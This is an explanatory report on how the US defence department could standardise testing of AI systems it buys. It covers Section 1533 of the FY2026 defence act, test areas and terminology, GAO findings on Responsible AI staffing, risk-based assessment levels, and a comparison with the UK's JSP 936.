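# Standardising the evaluation of AI models inside a defence department

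## What a defence department tests when it buys AI, and who does the testing

A defence department uses test and evaluation to find out what a piece of equipment can do, where it fails, and whether to buy or keep it. The US defence department (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has long had ways of testing aircraft, radios and munitions. It buys AI from many vendors, for uses as different as image analysis and office paperwork. Each purchase or development of a system is run as a programme, with its own manager, budget and requirements, and each programme has tended to test AI in its own way. Standardising evaluation means getting programmes to run the same tests in the same way wherever their systems are alike enough, so that people outside a programme can use its results. Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year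 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027.

### Three purchases

Three invented purchases show what there is to test, and how a good test result can come before a bad outcome.

An air base buys a detector that finds runway damage in photographs. After an attack, a drone photographs the runway, the detector marks craters and debris, and engineers use the marks to pick a strip long enough for aircraft to land. The vendor tested the detector on 2,000 photographs not used in training, and it found 95% of the damage. At the base, the drone's radio link compresses the photographs, which blurs small craters, and the detector misses many of them. The map software also plots each crater several metres from its true position.

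A military clinic buys a tool that reads medical records and flags patients who need a follow-up appointment. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients need one. The tool finds 180 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people. It classifies about 95% of the records correctly and passes its test. The nurses now have a list of 670 patients, nearly three-quarters of whom don't need an appointment. If they can phone 50 people a week, the last patient waits more than three months, and the nurses will probably start skipping names well before then.

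A headquarters buys a language model that condenses long documents into one page for staff officers. The model's summaries scored well against human-written ones on a public collection of articles. But the headquarters' own software passes only the first forty pages of each document to the model, and the annex that limits the scope of an order begins on page sixty. The summary is fluent and accurate about the first forty pages but omits the annex, and officers who have come to trust the tool do not open the original.

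The vendors' figures were honest in each case, but they described the model, which is the trained AI component. The department had bought a system, which combines the model with its software, hardware, users and procedures. The radio link, the clinic's phone list and the officers' reading habits are all part of that system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists five likely causes when such a system falls short of its mission: unrepresentative data, a flawed decision algorithm, inaccurate information reaching the algorithm, poor integration into the surrounding system, and a flawed plan for how people will use it. Testing the model alone can expose bad data or a bad algorithm, but it will not expose a radio link that degrades the photographs or a clinic with too few nurses.

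### The terms, and where official usage differs

Even testing the model alone is harder than testing most equipment. An aircraft that flies well at 3,000 metres and at 5,000 will almost certainly fly well at 4,000, and where its behaviour does change sharply, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers can use physics to predict the change. Machine learning has no comparable theory. A training process derives the model's rules from examples, and a small change in the input can produce a very different output. Failures may therefore be scattered across ordinary conditions rather than concentrated at the extremes. The Department of Defense warns its testers that standard statistical test designs, which assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is. It advises them to measure average and worst-case performance separately, using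 different methods if necessary.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The vendor's 2,000 photographs become a benchmark when somebody adds a rule, such as counting a mark as correct if it covers at least half of the crater.

Reliability is how dependably a system gives acceptable results under its stated conditions, including over repeated runs. The word comes from hardware, where engineers count the hours between failures of a pump. That measure suits learned models poorly, because software does not wear out and it is hard to predict when a model will make errors or how large they will be. The summariser could summarise the same document well in the morning and misleadingly in the afternoon, even though nothing had broken.

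Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those of training, whether naturally or because of an adversary. Official definitions differ, so two programmes could both report "robustness" but have measured different things. The 2025 guidebook defines it as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs, so it depends on the worst case. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect only two months earlier, uses the word for performance under changing conditions and against adversarial inputs. A runway detector that loses only a few points of accuracy in rain might look robust under the manual's definition, but if it also misses one enormous crater in full sunshine, it is not robust under the guidebook's.

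Bias is a systematic difference in error or output, and the word needs a label every time:

- **Statistical bias:** estimates that lean one way, as when the detector makes every crater too narrow.
- **Representation bias:** data that contain too little of something, such as records of older patients.
- **Fairness bias:** worse results for one group of people than for another. The guidebook's term "unwanted bias" has roughly this meaning.
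- **Ideological bias:** outputs that favour a political view.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency in people to misjudge how dependable an automated system is, as the officers who stopped opening the originals did.

The last two terms, developmental and operational testing, distinguish tests by stage and purpose. Developmental testing informs the design and checks the product against its specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative users can do the mission in realistic conditions. For the runway detector, a developmental test might measure missed craters at several levels of image compression. An operational test would put engineers on a damaged airfield at night, with aircraft waiting to land, and record whether the engineers chose a usable strip.

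### Four areas of testing

In guidance dated April 2024, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divided testing into four areas: the model, its integration into a system, its fit with human users, and operational testing. The CDAO (2024) announced the guidance publicly that May.

Model testing deals with the data and the trained model on their own. Testers keep some data out of training, choose a test design, and measure correctness along with properties such as robustness and bias. The CDAO also wants a written record covering at least the model's characteristics, its data sources, how the data was prepared, the modelling techniques and the metrics. This record is important for standardisation because without it, nobody outside the programme can tell what the runway detector's 95% is a percentage of.

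Integration testing starts after the model has been tested on its own and the system around it is stable. The CDAO advises teams to join the parts in small steps and test after each one, because components that work separately can behave unexpectedly together. It lists five things to examine: functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. Interoperability includes what happens when a retrained model replaces an old one and its outputs change. Ordinary things can disrupt a model at this stage, such as the guidebook's examples of a dirty camera lens and a new lightweight hardware component. A trial with the drone's real radio link would have shown that the runway detector had trouble with blurred craters.

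Testing with human users covers thirteen concepts, which the CDAO arranges around the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force officer John Boyd used to describe decisions in combat. One concept is workload, which is where the clinic's tool would have failed. Another is trust, which should be calibrated so that people rely on the system as much as its performance justifies and no more. The CDAO tells testers to judge the quality of training with representative users, and to keep engineers, contractors and specially skilled "golden" crews out of the sample. It found no ready-made measures for two of the concepts, namely the explanations a system gives of its outputs and the unplanned behaviour that emerges when people and machines interact.

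The CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines operational testing as evaluating a capability as it performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. The CDAO uses the term for any test under realistic mission conditions, including early tests as well as the formal one late in a purchase. Such tests are expensive, and no programme can afford to cover every condition its system will meet. Testers also have to judge how far results carry over to the field, work out what caused a given result, look for new threats, and watch for drift, a change in performance over time caused by changes in the data, the model or the setting.

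The four areas overlap, and the CDAO intends some of the work to begin during design and some to continue after the system enters service. The guidance offers concepts and advice for writing a test strategy, but two programmes can both follow it carefully and still produce figures that can't be compared.

### Who does the testing

Several organisations handle the runway detector before it reaches the base. The vendor trains the model and tests it first, and usually knows most about it. The contract determines how much of that knowledge the government receives. Vendors may regard their training data as intellectual property, especially synthetic data, which they generate rather than collect from the real world. If they decline to share the data, the Department of Defense expects testing to take longer and cost more.

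The programme manager runs the purchase. The manager's contract sets what the vendor must hand over, and the budget and schedule limit how much testing can happen. Government developmental testers work alongside the manager, and the 2025 guidebook is written for them. It groups the purposes of their work under four headings: describing performance, describing risk, informing the engineers, and informing those who manage the purchase. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programmes and, for other programmes on the oversight list, gives an independent analysis to the official who decides whether the purchase goes ahead.

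Operational test agencies plan and carry out the operational tests. Each military service or other component of the department designates its own agency, which puts some distance between the people who run the tests and the people who want the product to succeed. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the agencies should use all relevant data as fully as possible, including data from the vendor's own tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior official in the secretary's office, issued the manual and must approve any exception to its procedures for systems on the Director's oversight list.

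The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that carry the correct answer. That would fit the runway detector and probably the clinic's tool. The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, so it leaves out the summariser. The department plans to extend it when test procedures mature. The 2025 guidebook also leaves fuller treatment to a later edition and describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy. The department is already buying such models. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a hub for generative models, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports plans to add more models to it.

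Under the manual, the CDAO issues policy, guidance and methods for testing AI, and works with the Director and the under secretary on common tools. The manual does not give it the duty of approving a programme's test plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the deputy secretary placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, following the president's direction to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continue as before.

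### Why programmes test differently, and what it costs

Programmes test AI in incompatible ways, though nobody planned it, because each has its own requirement and its own budget. The requirement determines what is measured, so one air base asks for the share of craters found and another for the time needed to clear a landing strip. A manager who builds a test set that other programmes could use pays the whole extra cost but gets little of the benefit.

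Data and test tools also vary across the department. Components are responsible for checking and formally approving data, and each approval holds only for a specific intended use. Contracts differ in the access they give to a vendor's data. Teams have often written their own test software, although the CDAO now offers shared tools.

Many test methods from AI research are inadequate for defence programmes because the builder and the tester are separate, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024). A government tester may not have access to the model's internals or its training data, which a researcher can usually inspect.

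For years there was also little central direction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had issued no AI-specific guidance for acquiring major systems that include AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) described setting agency-wide test processes for AI as a challenge for the entire federal government. The US Air Force once faced a similar problem with aircraft. It set up a single test centre in 1951, partly to make test practice consistent while the number and variety of its aircraft grew quickly, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

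Some of the variety in testing is justified, because the weight given to rare, severe failures relative to typical performance should depend on the mission. A missed crater can destroy an aircraft, while a clumsy summary of a catering contract wastes a few minutes. But much of the variety has no such justification and can lead to duplicated work. Two programmes that want runway detectors may each photograph and label thousands of craters. A second clinic that wants the records tool may have to repeat the first clinic's trial, because the first recorded only an overall accuracy figure and not which version it tested.

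Differences between programmes' tests do the most harm when a department is choosing between vendors. Suppose vendor A's detector finds 95% of craters on dry concrete and 65% on wet, and the programme testing it used a set with 90% of the craters on dry concrete. That programme would report a detection rate of 92%. Vendor B's detector finds 92% on dry concrete and 84% on wet, and another programme tested it on an even mix and reported 88%. A appears to be four points ahead, but on the even mix it would score 80%, eight points behind B. A base in a rainy climate that relied on the two reports would buy the wrong detector.

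## Giving a central team the authority and staff to set common tests

The two runway detectors would have been comparable if someone had required both programmes to report results for wet and dry concrete separately. A central team could have tried to achieve this by testing both detectors itself, setting a binding rule, or publishing optional advice. These approaches need different amounts of authority and, perhaps more importantly, different numbers of staff.

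### Running tests, setting rules or giving advice

Central testing should give the most uniform results, because the same people run every detector on the same photographs with the same software. The photographs also stay with the central team, so vendors cannot train on them. The US government has begun something similar on the civilian side. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

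The number of AI uses would make it hard for a central team to test them all. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) put the number of AI uses reported across the US defence department at 378 in February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) mentions that they thought the true number was probably higher. A central laboratory for all of them would need access to classified networks and people who understand craters, medical records and staff orders. A queue would soon form, and programme managers with delivery dates would look for ways to avoid it.

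A team that sets rules can leave the testing to the programmes and the operational test agencies, who know the mission and already have some budget for testing. It still needs staff to interpret the rules. If a rule calls for separate results on wet concrete, one programme might count a damp runway as wet and another only standing water. Staff have to settle such questions, circulate the answers and read enough test reports to notice who has ignored them. The team also needs a way to enforce its rules, because a rule is only advice if a purchase can go ahead without the common results.

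Issuing advice takes the least authority, and a small office can revise it in weeks. Advice suits test methods that nobody is sure about yet. If the department had set binding rules for testing summarisers in 2024, every programme might now be repeating a test that measures the wrong thing. But advice gives a programme manager no new reason to pay for a test set that would mostly help other programmes.

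A department can combine these approaches, and the right mix probably depends on how many programmes share a product. If thirty offices use the same commercial language model, a central team can test the model once and share the results, and each office can then test its own system that uses the model. Fewer offices buy runway detectors, so a rule about what to measure and report would bring most of the benefit of central testing at much lower cost. A new test method could start as advice and become a rule once two teams have independently used it on the same model and got the same result.

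The CDAO's current role in the US defence department is fairly close to advisory. Its officials described the arrangement to GAO as federated, at least for Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO supplies policy and guidance, and the components must find their own staff and money to do the work.

### What Section 1533 orders

The U.S. Congress pushed the department towards common rules in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), which orders the defence secretary to form a cross-functional team of people from offices that normally report up separate chains. The head of the CDAO leads it. Other members represent the department's chief information officer, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials in charge of AI, information technology and purchasing in each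 military department. The team also has places for the AI and information technology chiefs of the Joint Staff and of every combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in one region or for one function). If each of these officials sends a separate representative, the team will have about thirty or more members.

Congress did not give a place on the team to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who issued the department's binding manual on AI testing, or to the operational test agencies. The secretary may add any component, and these look like the obvious choices. Otherwise the team could write a standard test without the people who run the final tests, who might then repeat the work in their own way.

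The team has six duties:

- develop a standard assessment framework for the AI models that the department already uses;
- set department-wide guidelines for evaluating models that it is considering;
- develop governance structures for the development, assessment, testing and deployment of models;
- identify suitable levels of assessment, based on the risk of a model's final use;
- establish ways for components to collaborate on this work;
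- develop processes for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

None of these duties requires the team to test a model. Section 1533 separately requires the secretary to use the framework to assess every major AI system (roughly, a deployed system with at least 500 users a year and ties to an important information system), but it does not say who will do the testing. The approval process is the closest thing to a sanction. Programmes will have to run the common tests if the team requires the results before any use can be approved, but they may not if the process requires only a description of the use.

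The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. It must also cover compliance with ethical principles, assessment methods with time periods for validating models, and security requirements, including those of the federal programme for authorising cloud services. Finally, it must have procedures for using other executive agencies' assessments, so the department could perhaps accept a NIST grade instead of repeating the test.

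Section 1533 does not use the words "reliability", "robustness" or "bias". The team can include reliability and fairness bias under the department's five ethical principles, which are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual defines "equitable" as fair and unbiased. The team would have to include robustness as a performance standard. It therefore has to choose which properties to test, define them and set any pass marks, and Section 1533 would allow it to produce a framework that covered some of them in only a sentence or two.

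In *The NDAA*, an analysis of the act's AI provisions, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find this latitude partly reasonable, because thresholds written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change. But they wanted more guidance on terms such as "governance structures", which Congress left undefined. They also doubt that the timetable suits a technology whose leading developers release new models many times a year.

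#### Functional leads

Section 1533 also divides some of the work by subject. The secretary must designate functional leads, organisations responsible for AI applications in a particular area, after considering their expertise, their stake in the area and their ability to set assessment standards. Congress chose one lead itself, the head of the CDAO, who covers business systems and must also give department-wide guidance on commercial models. The headquarters' summariser would therefore come at least partly under the CDAO, while the clinic's tool might go to a medical organisation.

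This could work well if the cross-functional team writes a common core of tests for every programme, and each lead adds a use profile, which sets further tests and thresholds for one kind of use. The timing is awkward, though, because the leads are due five months before the framework. A lead that moves quickly could have its own standards in place by the time the framework arrives, and standards would then differ between leads instead of between programmes.

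#### The dates

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The secretary establishes the cross-functional team |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary designates the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The department completes its assessment of major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The secretary designates a successor to the team |
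| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

The seven months between the framework and the end of the assessments look tight. If a quarter of the 378 reported uses involved major AI systems, the department would have to assess about 95 systems in 31 weeks, or about three a week, using procedures nobody had used before. It could start earlier with draft procedures, and probably should, because that would at least show which ones don't work.

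Public sources do not show whether the department met the first deadline. Section 1533 requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but does not require it to tell the public. Because the 30 days start only when a step is completed, missing a deadline does not trigger a briefing. Basumallik and colleagues see the briefing on the team's formation as a chance for Congress to ask about the direction of the work. They also describe the House and Senate drafts of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which cover autonomous weapons, AI purchasing, AI agents and AI incident reporting. Their July 2026 account mentions no change to Section 1533, though later drafts may have added one.

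The 2030 end date matters more for a team that runs tests than for one that only writes a report, because somebody has to keep replacing test data that vendors have seen, correcting scoring errors and deciding whether old results still count. The secretary must plan the transfer of the team's duties to its successor and report to Congress on the successor's activities at least once a year for three years. These requirements give the work some continuity, provided the successor also gets the people who know why the tests were designed as they were.

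#### Other bodies with related jobs

Other groups will also set AI requirements and evaluation policy. The same act requires a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI and a task force to set standard requirements for AI sandboxes (isolated computing environments for trying out models), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It also creates a steering committee for advanced AI, whose report to Congress must include a policy for evaluating such systems and is due on 31 January 2027, four months before the standard framework. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 added a review of purchasing, with 120 days to speed up the adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how the department would coordinate that review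 with the team's guidelines.

Military Times reports that Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The new bodies could easily make that worse, because a programme manager might have to satisfy the sandbox task force, a functional lead, the cross-functional team and an operational test agency, and complete a separate form for each.

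Another complication is that the CDAO has answered to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025, so the head of the cross-functional team works for an official who is represented on it. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the department's AI work, while Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said it would help the office move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move could help common testing, because the under secretary already approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programmes and could make the common tests a condition of approval. But the military departments may find it easier to resist an office that no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

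### Which rules bind, and who can waive them

The department already has both advice and binding rules on AI testing. The CDAO's 2024 guidance and the 2025 guidebook for developmental testers are advice. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, on operational testing, is binding on every part of the department and covers AI-enabled systems bought by any of the standard routes, including secret systems under special access controls. Under the manual, programme managers must give test organisations access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. A test strategy must include a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits.

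Even so, the manual standardises the procedure much more than the measurement. Each programme must include metrics such as accuracy in its test strategy and explain how it will tailor other metrics to its own needs. Both runway programmes could have followed the manual and still tested on different mixes of wet and dry concrete.

The manual also excludes whole classes of AI, including generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department had not extended the manual by July 2026, when *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of its manuals, still gave the original date of 9 December 2024 and showed no changes. The department had issued a new manual on cyber developmental testing that February, so it could still produce rules of this kind. For 19 months, then, the headquarters' summariser and the models on GenAI.mil would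 have had no procedures to follow under the manual.

Officials can also waive binding rules. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can already approve exceptions to the manual. The AI strategy that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued in January 2026 created a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The strategy treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and it aims to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Under the strategy, the CDAO must also bring existing AI policy guidance into line with it, according to EconoTimes.

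The board cannot waive Section 1533, so the department must have a framework and use it to assess its major AI systems. But the cross-functional team will write the detailed tests, which will probably count as department policy, so the board might be able to excuse a programme from running the summariser ten times on each document, for example, or from testing the runway detector in rain. There can be good reasons for a waiver, such as a war in which a mediocre detector is better than none. Waivers threaten standardisation when nobody outside the programme can see them. If the framework required every report to list the tests that a programme had skipped and who had agreed to skip them, a later buyer would at least know which results were missing.

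### The staff to do the work

A central team needs staff to use its authority, and GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 suggests that the CDAO has too few. The audit, prompted by a provision in a Senate report, covered Responsible AI in general, not just testing. But the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, so its staff are the sort of people the cross-functional team would want to borrow.

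The department has few Responsible AI staff whom a central team could borrow. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the others during the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move. If three people divided the 378 reported uses of AI equally, each would have 126. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. This is at best a rough measure of progress, because it counts small and large tasks equally.

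The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share information, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. For example, Bot Mutiny recounts that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force struggled to get other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure. The council has resumed its meetings but had no charter defining its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO thought that it could lapse again. A cross-functional team with thirty busy members could also stop meeting.

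GAO also surveyed ten components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use. The components included the military services, Cyber Command and several defence agencies, and the uses ranged from target recognition to AI agents. EconoTimes gives the answers:

| Question about the selected use | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
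| Will the system's outputs have continuous monitoring after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Has the component set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |

GAO warned that ten selected cases cannot represent the whole department, and some projects were at an early stage. The answer on risks is also easy to misread, because an office that has found risks in its system may just have looked harder than one that has found none. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for a central team, which could not tell whether the previous year's results still applied to the system in use.

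Bot Mutiny highlights two written comments from the survey. In one, a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. In the other, an Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Some programmes could not use a common test that runs only on unclassified networks or needs data that vendors will not release, even if the rules required it.

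Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the tenets come from a memo, which does not have the standing of a department instruction. Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. So the advice had some effect, but it left four offices with no matching requirements for a contractor or tester to work to.

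GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. According to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the audit came out. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out two older recommendations, which were to specify which organisations handle particular kinds of AI collaboration and to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the AI workforce, according to ExecutiveGov. The department had planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. Until that work is done, the department will find it hard to say how many of its people could run or check a common test.

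The department also lacks a routine way to learn from purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the department and three other agencies change their policies to require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed. If this requirement had existed, the first clinic to buy the records tool might have had to write down that its nurses could not keep up with the list.

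Section 1533 gives the cross-functional team no posts or budget. With staffing near the level GAO found, the CDAO could not test hundreds of systems and would struggle to check tests run by others. It could realistically start with a short core of common tests, and centrally test only the few commercial models that many offices share. It could then add tests as it added staff. A long list of rules that nobody has time to check would lead buyers to trust the results more than they should.

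### Named officers in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on named individuals. Its main policy is *JSP 936*, a joint service publication of November 2024 on dependable AI, the first part of which is a directive that staff must follow. *JSP 936* provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers in the ministry's main organisations, who oversee how their organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

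American components also designated or hired Responsible AI leads, which narrows the contrast with Britain. CDAO officials told GAO that appointing them was among the first lines of effort they completed. But the American leads are part of a plan that depends on each component finding the people and resources to carry it out, whereas a directive gives the British officers their role.

A named officer makes it easier to find out who accepted a weak result, but officers in two organisations could each approve a careful test of a similar detector and still have results that can't be compared, because the tests used different photographs. The British arrangement would therefore still need common tests set by a central team. The American framework could borrow the British idea of a named officer by having one person in each component sign every report to confirm that the programme ran the common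 tests, and answer for any that it left out.

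## Deciding how much testing each system needs

A central team with few staff cannot give every AI system a full trial, and most systems don't need one. Under Section 1533, the cross-functional team must identify assessment levels based on the risk of each model's final use, so the same model can need different levels in offices that use it differently. A language model might need a day of testing if it will shorten catering contracts, but several weeks if it will shorten operational orders.

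The US defence department has sorted systems by risk before. *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010), issued by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), allowed three levels of operational testing. An operational test agency judged how likely a capability was to fail and how much the failure would matter, then decided how much independent testing to add. Having the agency make this judgement helped, because a programme manager with a delivery date has a reason to rate the risk as low.

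The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) absorbed and cancelled those guidelines, but the idea is still in use. *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, advice from the department's university for purchasing staff (DAU), lets testers rely mainly on data from combined test events, without a separate operational test, if a risk analysis supports it. The Department of Defense's manual on AI also requires test strategies to draw on a "risk-based level of test assessment", but it does not list the levels, so the cross-functional team still has to define them.

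### Rating an error

Raters should start from a specific error, because one tool can make several kinds. If the runway detector misses a crater, an aircraft may hit it. If it marks a shadow as a crater, the engineers may waste a few minutes or reject a usable strip.

The chance of catching an error also depends on the kind of error. The clinic's tool wrongly flags 490 patients, and a nurse who opens their records can see that they don't need an appointment. It also misses 20 patients who do need one, and the nurses can't notice this because those patients aren't on the list. At the headquarters, officers could catch an omission by opening the original document, but they no longer do. The rating should reflect what people actually do, which testers can measure. The manual on AI already tells them to evaluate whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They could give officers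 ten summaries with known omissions and count how many omissions the officers notice.

A faulty tool does more harm when more people rely on it. If fifty clinics of the same size bought the records tool, it would miss 1,000 patients instead of 20. GenAI.mil is for millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. If a million of them each asked one question a week and one answer in 10,000 was bad, they would get 100 bad answers a week.

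Some errors can be undone only for a while. The clinic can phone a missed patient next month, unless the illness has got worse by then. The headquarters can correct a misleading summary until a unit acts on it. Once an aircraft has hit a crater, the error can't be undone. So it makes sense to judge catching and undoing together, by asking whether anyone would notice the error in time to fix it.

### Turning the answers into a level

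The worst credible error sets the starting level: 1 for lost time or money, 2 for an injury or a failed task, and 3 for deaths or a lost aircraft. The level rises by one if people would probably not notice the error in time to undo it, and by one if many sites rely on the same tool, up to a maximum of 3. A small number of users never lowers it. Averaging the answers would be a mistake because it could lower the level for a system with few users, even if an error could destroy an aircraft.

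At level 1, the programme runs a short set of common tests itself. At level 2, government testers run those tests and others for that kind of use, all on data the vendor has not seen. At level 3, an operational test agency adds a trial with representative users in realistic conditions.

A higher level usually requires more test cases too. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 5% of craters, testers need 59 test craters if the detector finds every one. A detector that misses a share *p* of craters has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding all *n* craters in a test, and 59 is the smallest *n* that brings this chance below 5% when *p* is 5%. With the same confidence, showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 craters, and fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the detector misses any, the testers need more. The calculation works only if the test craters resemble those the base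 will face.

At some point, more testing becomes a poor way to reduce risk. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) treat testing as a way to "buy down" risk in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, and ask when a team should not use it. If the air base can't find 3,000 suitable craters, it might be better to have an engineer drive along the chosen strip before the first landing.

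### What counts as a major system in US law

Congress drew a line of its own. The department must assess a system by the January 2028 deadline only if it is a "major artificial intelligence system", which means that it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is part of an information system, or materially affects how one operates. That information system must either have a high-impact rating under federal information-security law or be one whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or individuals.
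2. At least 500 of the department's users use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or functions of the department such as business operations, personnel management, administration or strategic planning.

The definition leaves out systems that serve only research, development, testing or evaluation and that nobody has deployed for operational use.

The third condition excludes hardly anything, so which systems qualify depends on the other two. The first covers the consequences of somebody compromising the information system, which in security usage normally means a breach. It leaves out the consequences of the model being wrong, although the clinic's tool could miss its 20 patients even on a perfectly secure network.

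The 500-user threshold leaves a larger gap because it does not account for the harm an error could cause. If 40 engineers use the runway detector, it is not a major system, even though one error could destroy an aircraft. Perhaps six nurses use the clinic's tool, but its errors affect 10,000 patients. The summariser has 700 users on an important network, so it would probably qualify as a major system even if officers used it only to summarise catering contracts.

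The text that the U.S. Congress enacted also leaves unclear what counts as one system. Fifteen air bases with 40 engineers each would have 600 users between them, but a programme could describe each base's installation as a separate system and stay under the threshold.

A threshold based on size has some merit, because an auditor can count user accounts in a morning, whereas officials can argue for months about how serious an error would be. According to Vincent, a Senate bill of October 2026 takes a similar approach and would impose security and incident reporting on companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. Neither threshold would cover a runway detector that a small firm sells to a few bases.

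The cross-functional team can close much of the gap itself, since its framework must cover all the AI models the department uses. The team could put a 40-user tool at level 3. But the tool would have no statutory deadline, and a short-staffed department will probably test the systems with deadlines first.

### The British risk ratings

The British directive has no user threshold. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the first part of JSP 936, each use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating that combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood. The rating decides who must approve the project:

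| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The main budget-holding organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

A project can therefore reach ministers even if it costs too little to need their approval on financial grounds. Teams must assess the risk at the start and again when a material change alters it. AI with kinetic effects, such as in weapons, and novel or contentious uses deserve special attention. Teams must refer a project to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when leaders at the top of the department should take responsibility for its ethical risk.

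The directive excludes common office tools if their output carries little risk, but it covers language models for personnel work and AI that supports planning. The summariser could be excluded or covered, depending on what officers put into it.

The ministry has not published the detailed assessment toolkit in the second part of JSP 936, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, a page in a training resource made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Vendors without access to the toolkit can't tell in advance what separates a moderate risk from a major one.

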